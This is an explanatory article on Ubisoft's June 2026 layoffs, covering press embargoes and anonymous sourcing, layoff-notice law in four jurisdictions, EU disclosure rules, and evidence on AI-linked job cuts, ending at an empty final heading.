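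A reporter could hardly have phoned someone in Belgrade for comment without revealing that the studio was closing, even though nobody has reported that Ubisoft banned calls to outsiders. Secrecy would have prevented some of the most useful calls, much as the FDA's rule did, and anybody who wanted to protect the Belgrade staff had to accept that.

The FDA's reporters were better off than those covering Ubisoft in two ways. They knew the subject and the terms when they agreed, so they could refuse, and the *Times* could tell its readers what it had accepted. A one-line statement that Ubisoft had supplied the information under embargo would have answered much of the criticism in June.

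#### What Kotaku said happened in 2015

Games reporters have a particular reason to say yes to Ubisoft quickly. In November 2015, Kotaku's then editor-in-chief, Stephen Totilo, published *A Price of Games Journalism*, which described how two large publishers had cut the site off after it published leaked information about their unannounced games. Bethesda, which makes the *Fallout* games, had done so for about two years, and Ubisoft, to a lesser degree, for about one. Kotaku went without the early review copies, event invitations and answers to questions that other outlets were getting.

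Kotaku had published secrets it learned from other people, much as Insider Gaming did in 2026, and had not broken an embargo. So the episode is little evidence of what Ubisoft would do to a reporter who broke a promise, but it suggests that displeasing Ubisoft could harm even an outlet that had promised nothing. A small site that depends on reviewing games before release might therefore hesitate to ask too many questions.

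The episode was more than ten years old by June 2026, and nobody has reported that Ubisoft threatened anyone over the layoffs, so it would be unfair to make too much of it. Clownfish TV blamed the weakness of the games press more generally, citing layoffs at Eurogamer and elsewhere and an estimate that the number of working games journalists had fallen by about a quarter since late October 2025. Clownfish TV got that estimate third-hand, and its article's account of the decline isn't entirely reliable. The article lists *Game Informer* among the casualties but also cites as a source a story the magazine published on 10 June.

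The general point is still plausible. A smaller newsroom has less time to chase its own sources and more use for a ready-made story. That helps explain why a reporter might agree to a blind embargo, but an editor can prevent this fairly easily by telling staff never to accept an embargo until they know the subject.

### Crediting "a source" for the company's own news

In the second half of the remark that IBTimes UK quoted, Henderson objected to outlets publishing the information "like we learned info from sources rather than the company itself", which he thought was worse than keeping an embargo on layoffs. The critics are clearly right to object to this practice, whether or not any particular outlet did it that day.

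The AP allows an unnamed source only when the material is information rather than opinion and is vital to the story, there is no other way to get it, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. It also expects a story to explain why the source wanted anonymity and to describe the source more fully than "a source". Reuters tells its journalists never to deliberately mislead readers about sourcing. The SPJ code reserves anonymity for people who may face danger, retribution or other harm.

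A Winnipeg programmer who talks to Insider Gaming before agreeing severance terms easily fits these rules, but a press office doesn't. The company won't fire a spokesperson for passing on an announcement at its request, and it can put its name to the information whenever it likes.

PC Gamer cited "a source familiar with the matter" and Kotaku used similar wording on 10 June. Neither gave a reason for leaving the source unnamed, so neither would have met the AP's rule, but most games sites have never claimed to follow it. VGC used the phrase "VGC understands", which doesn't mention a source.

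None of this is evidence that these outlets got the news from Ubisoft's press office or accepted an embargo. The total of 380 was in Ubisoft's message to its staff, and somebody gave Insider Gaming the text. Any employee who read it could have given the same number to Kotaku or PC Gamer. Clownfish TV advised readers to check whether every outlet publishes at the same minute, to see who wrote the schedule. That test is of limited use because sites copy each other within minutes and an internal announcement can set off several leaks at once.

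Somebody might defend the practice by pointing out that the company often insists on it. Press officers commonly offer information "on background", meaning that a reporter can use it but can't attribute it to the company by name. A reporter who refuses those terms has to go without the information. The phrase "a source familiar with the matter" is also literally true, since a Ubisoft press officer is familiar with Ubisoft's layoffs.

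But the phrase can mislead even if it is literally true. A reader will probably imagine an employee taking a risk to get the truth out, and may think the reporting is more independent than it is. The reader also doesn't learn that the company supplied the figure, which is good evidence that the figure is correct, or at least that it is the one the company wants to stand behind.

It can also make one source look like several. TheSixthAxis credited Insider Gaming with the story and described Game Developer and VGC as "adding weight" to it. That is reasonable if the three reports had separate sources. But if several outlets had all heard from the same press office, they would be repeating one confirmation, and readers couldn't tell. Nobody has established which was the case here.

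Insider Gaming should explain its own sourcing too, because the unnamed "Ubisoft source" in Straw's story sounded much like a press office. If the quotation did come from Ubisoft's press office, Henderson's own site did what he was complaining about, perhaps because Ubisoft would not provide it on any other terms. It may equally have come from a manager who talks that way.

Other reports handled this better. Palumbo put Ubisoft's denial about Montréal in a labelled update that named the company, so readers knew whose claim it was. In November, when Ubisoft cut 166 jobs in Montréal and Québec City, VGC printed a statement from "a Ubisoft spokesperson" that included a promise of severance, extended health care benefits and help finding new work. It used "VGC understands" for a separate detail, that most of the cuts related to projects Ubisoft had cancelled or scaled back. Readers could see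 which parts Ubisoft was willing to say openly, and the company was evidently able to announce layoffs under its own name.

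## What the law says about who must be told first

Ubisoft and Tom Henderson disagreed about the embargo, but both thought employees should hear about job cuts from their employer first. The law at all four sites sets how long before a job ends the employer must give notice or start talks. It doesn't require the employer to tell staff before reporters, and it doesn't forbid a press embargo.

| Site | Whom the employer must tell | When |
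|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | The provincial labour minister, with an immediate copy to staff or their union | Ten weeks before the first job ends |
| Belgrade | The National Employment Service and any representative union | Before adopting a redundancy programme |
| Barcelona | Employee representatives, with a copy to the labour authority | Before deciding on dismissals, and at least 30 days before any take effect |
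| San Francisco | Affected employees, the state, the local workforce board, and the chief elected officials of the city and county | 60 days before the layoffs |

### Winnipeg: ten weeks, or ten weeks' pay

The Government of Manitoba's *Termination of Employment* sets out the notice employers must give when they end 50 or more jobs within four weeks: ten weeks for 50 to 100 employees, 14 weeks for 101 to 299, and 18 weeks for 300 or more. Ubisoft's Winnipeg studio, with about 65 staff, fell in the lowest band. The count excludes some people, such as those in their first 30 days, but the rule would still have applied unless more than 15 of the staff were excluded.

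The group rule requires longer notice than Manitoba's ordinary rule, which gives one week to a new employee and up to eight weeks after ten years. The programmer who posted on LinkedIn after about six years at the studio would normally have been entitled to six weeks, but gets ten under the group rule, as does someone hired in the spring.

Under the Employment Standards Code (Government of Manitoba, 2020), the employer formally notifies the minister first and must "immediately" give a copy of the notice to the union. If there is no union, the employer can give each employee a copy or post one at the workplace. The notice must include the reasons for the cuts, the dates, and the number of people in each type of job. The minister may then set up a committee of managers and employees to look for ways to save the jobs or help people find new ones.

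But an employer can pay staff for the ten weeks instead of letting them work. The employee must get at least what they would have earned in that time, even if they start another job right away. Lercher and Nudler, in a law firm's summary for employers, also describe the group requirement as notice or pay. An employer can therefore tell employees that the studio is closing and dismiss them the same day without breaking this rule, as long as it pays them for the ten weeks.

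If Ubisoft gave notice on 10 June and kept staff employed during the notice period, the first jobs could have ended on 19 August. It is unclear whether Ubisoft did this or paid them instead of giving notice. Paying staff doesn't obviously remove the separate duty to notify the minister, although the minister can waive that duty if the employer applies.

### Belgrade: a programme before the dismissals

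Serbia is not in the EU, so only Serbian law applied to the cuts in Belgrade. According to *Restructuring a Cross Border Workforce*, a guide by the law firm Kinstellar, an employer in Serbia must adopt a redundancy programme if it plans to make at least 20 people redundant within 90 days, regardless of its size. The roughly 100 job cuts in Belgrade were far above that threshold.

The programme is a document in which the employer explains why it is cutting the jobs, who holds them, and what it will do for those employees. The employer first sends a draft to the National Employment Service and the representative trade union. The union can give an opinion, but the employer doesn't have to follow it. Skipping this process can still make the dismissals unlawful, according to Zunic Law's *Technological Redundancy in Serbia*.

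Kinstellar says employers must consult a representative union within the company. It is unclear whether the Belgrade studio had one. According to the Council of Europe, Serbia has also accepted the European Social Charter's article on informing and consulting workers about collective redundancies. The principle therefore extends beyond sending a form to a government office.

None of this determines when the staff in Belgrade should have been told. An employer can decide to close a studio, announce the closure, and then complete the programme before ending any contracts. Ubisoft's description of the closure as a decision is therefore compatible with Serbian law, but it doesn't show how much of the paperwork was complete by 10 June.

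### Why Barcelona's cuts were a proposal

In Spain, an employer must hold talks with employee representatives before deciding on collective dismissals. The EU directive on collective redundancies, 98/59/EC, applies as soon as an employer is "contemplating" them. It requires the employer to consult the representatives in good time, try to reach an agreement, and discuss ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2005, in the German case *Junk*, that an employer can't give people notice of dismissal until the consultation is over.

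This is why Henderson's copy of the internal message describes the closure of Winnipeg as a decision and the cuts in Barcelona as a proposal. Manitoba lets an employer decide first and then give notice. If Ubisoft had told its Spanish staff that 51 of them were definitely leaving, their union would have had good evidence that the consultation was a sham. The difference in wording therefore doesn't show that Ubisoft had more doubt about Barcelona than about Winnipeg.

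Spain's version of the procedure, in Article 51 of the Workers' Statute, covers cuts of at least 10% of the workforce in a company of 100 to 299 people, or at least 30 jobs in a larger one. The 51 job cuts were enough under either test. The employer opens the consultation in writing and copies in the labour authority. The talks last up to 30 days, and both sides must negotiate in good faith.

After the consultation, the employer can go ahead without an agreement. The labour authority can't veto the dismissals, but a court can annul them if the employer skipped the consultation or withheld required documents. The union's demand for a new project that would keep all 51 people in work was the kind of proposal the talks were meant to cover, though Ubisoft had no duty to accept it.

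In Barcelona, the formal 30-day negotiation period probably began later than the announcement on 10 June. Thirty days from that date ended on 10 July, but an employee said that negotiations would continue on 16 July. Spanish law gives employees at least a week to form a negotiating committee before the 30 days start.

Under the directive, a subsidiary must consult even if its parent company decided on the cuts, so Ubisoft's head office in France could not have avoided the duty by making the decision itself. Nor can the subsidiary use the parent's failure to share information as an excuse. In a 2009 case about a computer factory in Finland owned by an international group, the same court held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic decision forces the employer to contemplate or plan redundancies. The timing of Ubisoft's portfolio review therefore matters, but there is no public record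 of when it reached that point for Barcelona.

The law restricts one group in Barcelona, the employees' representatives, from talking to the press. They must keep information secret if the company expressly gave it to them in confidence and had a legitimate reason to do so. The company has no matching duty towards them, so it can brief a reporter on plans that a union delegate has to keep secret.

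### San Francisco: from 10 June to 10 August

The California Employment Development Department's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)* compares the federal WARN law with California's stricter one. California's law applies to workplaces that have had 75 or more employees in the past year and covers any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days. The federal law generally covers a layoff of that size only if it also affects a third of the full-time staff at the site. The 93 layoffs in San Francisco exceeded California's threshold regardless of how many people worked there.

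LayoffTracker gives the notice date as Wednesday 10 June and the effective date as Monday 10 August, 61 days later. Employees must receive the notice at least 60 days before the layoffs take effect. If Ubisoft gave it to them on 10 June, the effective date is one day after the earliest the law allows, Sunday 9 August.

The method of delivery matters when the margin is that small. A letter that arrived on Thursday 11 June would still have been in time, but one that arrived on Friday would have given the employee only 59 days' notice, one day too few. An employer that gives too little notice owes back pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60, and California can add a civil penalty of $500 a day. There is no sign that any notice arrived late.

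An employer can tell people to stop working on the day they get the notice, as long as it keeps paying them. The 60 days give workers two more months of wages and some time to look for work, which is much more useful than hearing the news an hour before the press. WARN doesn't require employers to tell workers before the press.

The notice must identify the site and a company contact, and give the dates and the number of workers in each affected job. Since January, it must also explain whether the employer will arrange help for those workers, such as job-search support, and through whom, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026).

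Federal rules let an employer send government offices a short notice with only the site, a contact, the date of the first job cuts and the number of people affected, if it keeps the other details available. The lack of job titles in the San Francisco filing therefore isn't necessarily a fault.

WARN also guarantees some publicity. Anyone can ask the state for the notices, and it aims to answer reporters within ten days. Ubisoft could influence who reported the San Francisco layoffs first, but it couldn't keep them secret for long.

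### What investors had a right to know

Ubisoft's shares trade on Euronext Paris, so the EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies to it. The regulation is meant to stop people trading on news that other investors don't have. It defines inside information as information about a company that is precise, not yet public, and likely to significantly affect the share price if published. A company must publish inside information about itself as soon as possible.

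This is hard to reconcile with the principle that staff should hear first. If the job cuts were inside information, Ubisoft could not spend the day telling one office after another before it told investors, unless it met the conditions for a delay. The AMF, the French market regulator, lists these conditions in *Ce qu'il faut absolument retenir du règlement sur les abus de marché*: immediate publication would probably harm the company's legitimate interests, the delay would not mislead the public, and the company can keep the information confidential. The second condition changed on 5 June 2026. The information must now not be "in contrast" with the company's latest public communication on the subject, according to *Listing Act* by the law firm Eubelius.

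#### Could it tell reporters first?

The regulation also limits selective disclosure, which means giving inside information to some outsiders before everyone else. A company that does this on purpose must publish the information at the same time, unless the recipient owes a duty of confidentiality, which can come from a contract. It is debatable whether a reporter's emailed promise to hold a story until 1 pm creates that duty, and a company would be unwise to rely on it for news that could move its share price.

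Briefing many reporters would not count as publication. Revue Banque describes a French case in which a company invited more than 900 people to a conference call, and about 50 analysts and journalists took part, some from the big international news agencies. The AMF held that the information they heard was still not public. Ubisoft also could not have relied on Insider Gaming to make the news public. In April 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Brännelius* that only the company itself can make inside information public, according to the title of an article in Bulletin Joly Bourse (2026).

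The regulation applied to the embargo only if the cuts were inside information.

#### The rule that changed five days earlier

Until June 2026, a company could be required to publish the steps towards a decision as well as the decision. The standard example is the carmaker Daimler, whose chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, started discussing his early departure in the spring of 2005. Daimler announced it only when the supervisory board approved it on 28 July, and the share price rose sharply. Investors who had sold before the announcement sued. The Court of Justice decided in 2012 that an intermediate step, such as Schrempp's agreement with the board's chairman, could be precise enough to count as inside information. *Inside Information in Protracted Processes after the Listing Act* (Ferrarini and Gargantini, 2026) traces the EU's later rules back to that case.

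Under an EU rule change that took effect on 5 June 2026, a company has to publish only the final event in what the regulation calls a protracted process, although the ban on insider trading still covers the earlier steps. The company has to publish sooner if the information leaks. CMS's *Allégement des obligations en matière de prospectus et d'abus de marché* (2026) gives the example of a market rumour precise enough to show that the information is no longer confidential.

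The change helped Ubisoft most with Barcelona, where the process was still going on, and less with Winnipeg and Belgrade, because the company had already decided to close them. A more detailed EU regulation with examples of final events came too late to apply, because it took effect on 19 July, according to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* (2026). Ferrarini and Gargantini also think it is still unsettled how the new rule treats events inside a listed company's subsidiaries, where studio closures usually happen.

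#### Were the cuts big enough to matter?

The law sets no percentage of staff at which job cuts become inside information, so the 2.3% figure doesn't settle whether these cuts qualified. The main argument that they didn't is that Ubisoft had already told investors to expect something similar. In its annual results on 20 May, Ubisoft (2026) said that its savings programme still had to reduce fixed costs from about €1.435 billion to €1.25 billion a year, partly through restructurings, and warned of restructuring costs in the current year. It also reported that its headcount had fallen by about 1,200 in twelve months.

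The counterargument is that a plan doesn't reveal which studios will close, or when. Dividing Ubisoft's fixed costs by its headcount gives about €86,000 per employee, so 380 job cuts might save €33 million a year. This figure is very rough, since wages differ widely between Belgrade and San Francisco, but it would be about 18% of the savings Ubisoft still had to find. Some investors would want to know that. They also wouldn't have to agree on whether the cuts were good or bad news. Ferrarini and Gargantini cite a 2015 ruling that information can be precise even if nobody can predict which way the price will move.

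The cuts probably weren't inside information. €33 million is small beside the €1.3 billion operating loss in the same results, and the June announcement mostly showed that Ubisoft was doing what it had said it would do. A regulator could disagree, especially if the cuts came with a change in Ubisoft's forecasts. *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, points out that companies must also be able to justify a decision not to publish if the regulator asks.

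It is not clear whether Ubisoft issued a regulatory announcement on 10 June. TheSixthAxis reported the next day that there was still no public statement, which suggests Ubisoft didn't issue one, but a games site might easily miss a notice to the stock exchange. If the cuts weren't inside information, this regulation did not require an announcement.

Nothing publicly known about the announcement establishes that Ubisoft broke any of these rules. Neither Aftermath nor 80 Level mentions a complaint, an official inquiry or a ruling about it, but both wrote soon after the news and could not have covered anything that came later.

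### What Ubisoft was free to choose

Ubisoft could choose when to announce the cuts, the order in which offices heard, and whether to involve reporters. It could have told everyone at once, for example at 5 pm in Belgrade and Barcelona, when it was 10 am in Winnipeg and 8 am in San Francisco, which is early but possible. It could then have told the press an hour later, without an embargo.

One reason not to do this is the stock market. Trading in Paris ends at 5:35 pm, and Ubisoft published its May results at 5:40. A cautious company might hold any big announcement until trading ends, even if it didn't think the news was inside information. But Belgrade is in the same time zone as Paris, so staff there would then hear at about six, when many had gone home. This may partly explain why some people in Belgrade were reportedly still being told so late in the day, though Ubisoft has never said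 so.

A single meeting for everyone would also have been more impersonal. Managers who speak to people one at a time can answer questions about severance or a work visa, but the last people they reach may already have heard the news from a colleague or a website. Legally, it was up to Ubisoft to decide which drawback was worse.

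## How many job cuts in 2026 were linked to AI?

US employers cited AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, about a fifth of the total. There doesn't seem to be a comparable global count. IBTimes UK opened its report on Ubisoft by saying that layoffs were accelerating globally as AI "increasingly replaces jobs across industries, including the gaming sector", but gave no figures for this.

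Employers blamed AI for job cuts much more often in 2026 than in 2025, although US layoff announcements fell overall. But there is much less evidence that AI had taken over the work of the people who lost their jobs, especially in games.

### What "AI-linked" can mean

A company can link a job cut to AI in at least four ways, but AI takes over the work in only one of them.

TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) describes a possible example of AI directly replacing workers, which is what most people imagine when they read that AI is replacing jobs. Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses, and their union said this was a direct result of an AI-powered system. The union has an interest in the dispute, but it named the employer and the jobs, so its claim could be checked.

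An employer may instead cut staff to free up money for AI, even if no AI takes over their tasks. Microsoft cut about 9,000 jobs in July 2025, just after a financial year in which it had planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI. Microsoft didn't say that the layoffs paid for the data centres.

Some employers cut jobs because they expect AI to help later. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It tied the plan to automation, most of which presumably isn't running yet. If the automation works less well than planned, P&G may still need some of those workers.

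Finally, a company may mention AI to make an ordinary cut seem forward-looking. This is hard to prove because it depends on what executives were thinking. Amazon came close to an example in October 2025, when it announced 14,000 job cuts in a message that discussed how AI was transforming business. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and were about the company's culture.

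These motives can overlap in a single round of layoffs. A bank might replace some call-centre staff with a chatbot, cut others because it hopes to have a better chatbot next year, and describe all the layoffs as an AI transformation to appeal to investors.

### The count of 142,393

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it totals the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. A cut counts as AI-attributed if the employer named AI as a reason, whether or not AI was the cause.

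The firm counted 692,510 announced cuts from January to November (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), of which 142,393 were attributed to AI (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That is 20.6%, which most outlets round to 21%.

The monthly figures vary so much that the average is a little misleading.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | Share |
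|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| August and September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 7.7% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

(The figures for August and September come from subtracting the other months from the running totals, so they could be slightly off if the firm revised anything.)

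May and November together account for 42% of the year's AI-attributed cuts. IBTimes UK wrote in June, just after the record month, when the claim about AI looked stronger than it would have in October. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason employers gave most often, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

"Accelerating" is harder to defend, because total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, which had made very large cuts in 2025, but cuts outside government still fell by between a fifth and a quarter. The lower total also raises AI's share. If employers had announced as many cuts as in 2025, the same 142,393 cuts linked to AI would have been 12% of the total.

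#### What the count leaves out, and what it lets in

Challenger's figure is based on the reasons employers gave for their cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that nobody independently checks those reasons. The total therefore combines all four kinds of AI-linked cut, and it leaves out cuts by companies that replaced people with AI without saying so.

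The article also suggests that an AI plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify the work it changes or the skills it builds. This is a sensible test for telling some of these cuts apart, but outsiders rarely see enough of a company's plans to apply it.

The count covers announcements rather than departures, so a plan that takes years can appear in a single month. P&G's plan for 2030 may account for a large part of November's AI figure. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790.

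On the other hand, Lichtenberg notes that a count of announced layoffs doesn't include hiring freezes or teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. These are probably the easiest ways for an employer to use AI to save on salaries, since they need no severance pay and attract no headlines. The count also leaves out freelancers who stop getting commissions.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's total since it began tracking AI in 2023 is 214,218, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Without November, the total is about 193,000. The two figures are close, but they only weakly corroborate each other because both rely on what employers said. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, also complains that the bank hasn't shown how it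 counts.

All of these numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover in the US labour market. Government data show that US employers usually lay off or fire between 1.5 and 2 million people a month. The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of that total.

### What employers tell the government

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI on an official layoff notice. Since March 2025, companies filing a WARN notice there have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that say yes are asked to name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

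GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that New York received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers in nearly a year, covering almost 28,300 workers, and that none gave AI as the reason. If New York employers had cited AI as often in these notices as US employers did in their 2025 layoff announcements, notices citing AI would have covered about 1,300 of those workers.

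The National Law Review offers two explanations: either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it is and businesses aren't reporting it. The second seems likely to be at least part of the answer, because ticking a box on a government form gains nobody anything and could lead to awkward questions from regulators or a union. An executive who tells investors about AI, by contrast, may hope to raise the share price. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

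The form also misses small job cuts. New York's law generally applies only when at least 25 people at a site lose their jobs, so a hospital that laid off 12 nurses would not normally have to file a notice.

The count of zero is still evidence against the largest claims about AI job cuts. An employer that had openly replaced hundreds of people at one site with AI would have taken a risk by leaving the box blank, since former staff could contradict it. But the figures cover only the form's first year, before AI-attributed cuts peaked in May 2026.

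Other states are trying something similar. In October, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether layoffs are related to AI or other new technology. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that a California law signed on 30 September adds a disclosure for layoffs caused by AI or other automated technology. The law takes effect in July 2027, too late for the notice Ubisoft filed in San Francisco, and the state will have to publish a summary every quarter. Whether this works better than New York's checkbox will depend on whether anyone verifies employers' answers.

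### What payroll and employment data show

Economists can avoid the problem of employers' motives by looking at who has a job. They usually rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, which they call exposure, and check whether employment in the most exposed ones has fallen behind the rest. This method can detect hiring freezes as well as layoffs, but it can't identify particular jobs lost to AI.

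#### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, provides the best evidence that AI is already reducing employment. It uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It compares people of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after generative AI spread, and adjusts for anything that affected a whole firm at once.

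Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations were doing fine. An August 2026 study from the same lab, which Faisal cited, estimated that employment for this age group in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

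The main objection is the timing, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring. New graduates suffer first in any slowdown, and many of the jobs exposed to AI are in technology. Adjusting for each firm's fortunes helps a lot because it compares workers within the same company, but a firm that overhired junior programmers might still cut back on them in particular.

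The decline also needn't involve any layoffs, since a company can simply hire fewer graduates.

#### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reached a less alarming conclusion in October 2025, working with the Brookings Institution. It measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households that is used to calculate the US unemployment rate.

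Their measure, a dissimilarity index, adds up the changes in each occupation's share of all workers, counting rises and falls alike as positive, and halves the total. If customer service fell from 5% to 4% of workers while nursing rose from 3% to 4%, and nothing else changed, the index would be one percentage point, meaning that 1% of workers would have had to switch occupations to produce the new mix.

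The researchers found no discernible disruption. The mix of jobs was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT was released.

This method would probably detect a collapse in office work, but it could easily miss what Stanford found, because workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a tiny part of the labour force and the survey reaches few of them. The two results are therefore compatible. The Yale study is also more than a year old, and AI systems have become much better at long tasks since then.

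#### Industries that use more AI

Goldman's economists compared industries instead. According to Lichtenberg, they found that outside manufacturing, industries that had adopted more AI tended to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The relationship was statistically significant. The adoption figures come from a Census Bureau survey, which found that 25% of US workplaces now use AI. The effects were clearest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

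As of June, the bank modelled a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. At that rate, the loss would be about 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

A correlation between industries doesn't show what caused the job losses. The industries that adopted AI fastest include the ones that hired most aggressively during the pandemic, so some would have shrunk anyway. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) casts further doubt on AI as the cause, reporting little evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive and citing an analytics company's finding that people who use it work 90 minutes longer a day. The finding about hours is weaker evidence than it sounds, because busy people may be the ones who turn to AI, and longer hours for the remaining staff would be consistent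 with job cuts.

Goldman also found an effect in the opposite direction, with construction work connected to data centres 319,000 jobs above its usual trend since 2022. But those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily take one.

### Is a larger wave still coming?

Economists can expect AI to displace many workers even if it caused few layoffs in 2026. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This makes sense because a profitable company can put off painful cuts until it starts to struggle, and only then discovers how much of the work software can do. The technology may therefore be ready well before the layoffs come. Goldman thinks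 the layoff wave is only delayed, according to the headline of *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

People who lose jobs exposed to AI already seem to have a harder time finding new work. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are worst affected. That fits with Stanford's results if employers are hiring fewer people for these jobs in general, which would keep young people out and make it hard for older people to return.

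AI-attributed cuts have also spread beyond technology companies, to P&G and the insurer Allstate (24/7 Wall St., *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record, though not all were because of AI.

The best evidence against large-scale job losses from AI is the low number of new claims for unemployment benefit, which fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, many of them should be claiming benefits. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that there were stories about AI replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

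Low unemployment claims are less reassuring for people who have never had a job, such as new graduates, because they usually can't claim. Payrolls also fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The combination of few dismissals and weak hiring is roughly consistent with AI mostly reducing recruitment, but also with employers being nervous about the economy. Announced hiring plans were up 36% on the year, which is slight evidence against both explanations.

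The evidence so far supports a modest version of IBTimes UK's claim. AI is probably making certain jobs harder to get, particularly for young people, and some employers have replaced staff with it. Briggs could be right about the next recession, but his argument is hard to test before one happens.

### Game studios

Neither these studies nor Challenger's published sector figures cover the games industry separately, and Challenger's entertainment category includes bars and hotels. The evidence for games is mainly surveys, company statements and the timing of the layoffs.

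The timing suggests that AI wasn't what started them. The developer Farhan Noor, who keeps a widely used tracker, counted about 10,500 games layoffs in 2023 and 14,600 in 2024, when AI could do much less of a developer's work than it could by 2026. Notebookcheck's *Ubisoft announces layoffs following successful launch of Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced* dates the wave from 2022 and lists other causes:

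- companies hired too many people during the pandemic boom
- big-budget games became slower and more expensive to make
- higher interest rates pushed investors to demand profits sooner
- mergers left companies with overlapping roles
- studios cancelled games that had been in development for years

Notebookcheck lists five causes of job cuts and mentions AI only at the end, where "AI-assisted development tools" are one of several things companies now invest in, along with mobile and live-service games. It doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, but all five would have led to job cuts without AI.

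Its article also has a picture generated with ChatGPT where it might have used an illustrator's or photographer's work. Companies don't announce a layoff when they make that kind of substitution. Game companies buy a lot of art, writing and translation from freelancers and outside studios, so people in games could be losing a good deal of work to AI without any effect on counts of job cuts.

The organisers of the Game Developers Conference, a large annual industry event in San Francisco, surveyed about 2,300 developers for their 2026 report. Of these, 28% had lost a job in the previous two years, and the figure was 33% in the US. About 36% used generative AI at work, mostly for tasks like research and brainstorming, and 52% thought generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 30% a year earlier.

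Layoffs were very common among the people who answered the survey, and most of them weren't using generative AI in their own work. The survey can't show that AI is causing the layoffs. Respondents chose to take part, so people who had lost jobs may have been more likely to answer. Developers can also dislike generative AI for reasons unrelated to layoffs, such as its use of artists' work without permission.

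The most direct evidence of AI replacing workers at a game studio comes from King, the Microsoft-owned company behind *Candy Crush*. When King was cutting about 200 jobs in 2025, staff told Mobilegamer.biz that AI tools they had helped build would take over work from level designers and writers. The claim is plausible because a puzzle game needs thousands of similar levels, but it rests on unnamed sources and is weak evidence about studios that make games like *Assassin's Creed*.

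Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of *Final Fantasy*, said in November 2025 that it wanted AI to automate 70% of its testing and debugging by the end of 2027. Testers have good reason to worry about this target, although it doesn't show that the technology works.

Microsoft's games business also made some of the largest cuts of 2026. Xbox cut 1,600 jobs by July and planned to cut another 1,600 through 2027, according to Notebookcheck. Microsoft may have cut staff to help pay for AI, because it spends so much on data centres. A more ordinary explanation is that it bought the publisher Activision Blizzard for $69 billion in 2023 and has been cutting games jobs ever since. When Xbox made cuts in July 2025, its then head, Phil Spencer, told staff that the aim was to focus on areas of growth and remove layers of management, and did not name AI as a reason. Microsoft might prefer not to mention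 AI, but its AI budget alone doesn't show which of the Xbox jobs would have survived without that spending.

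## Did AI cause Ubisoft's cuts?

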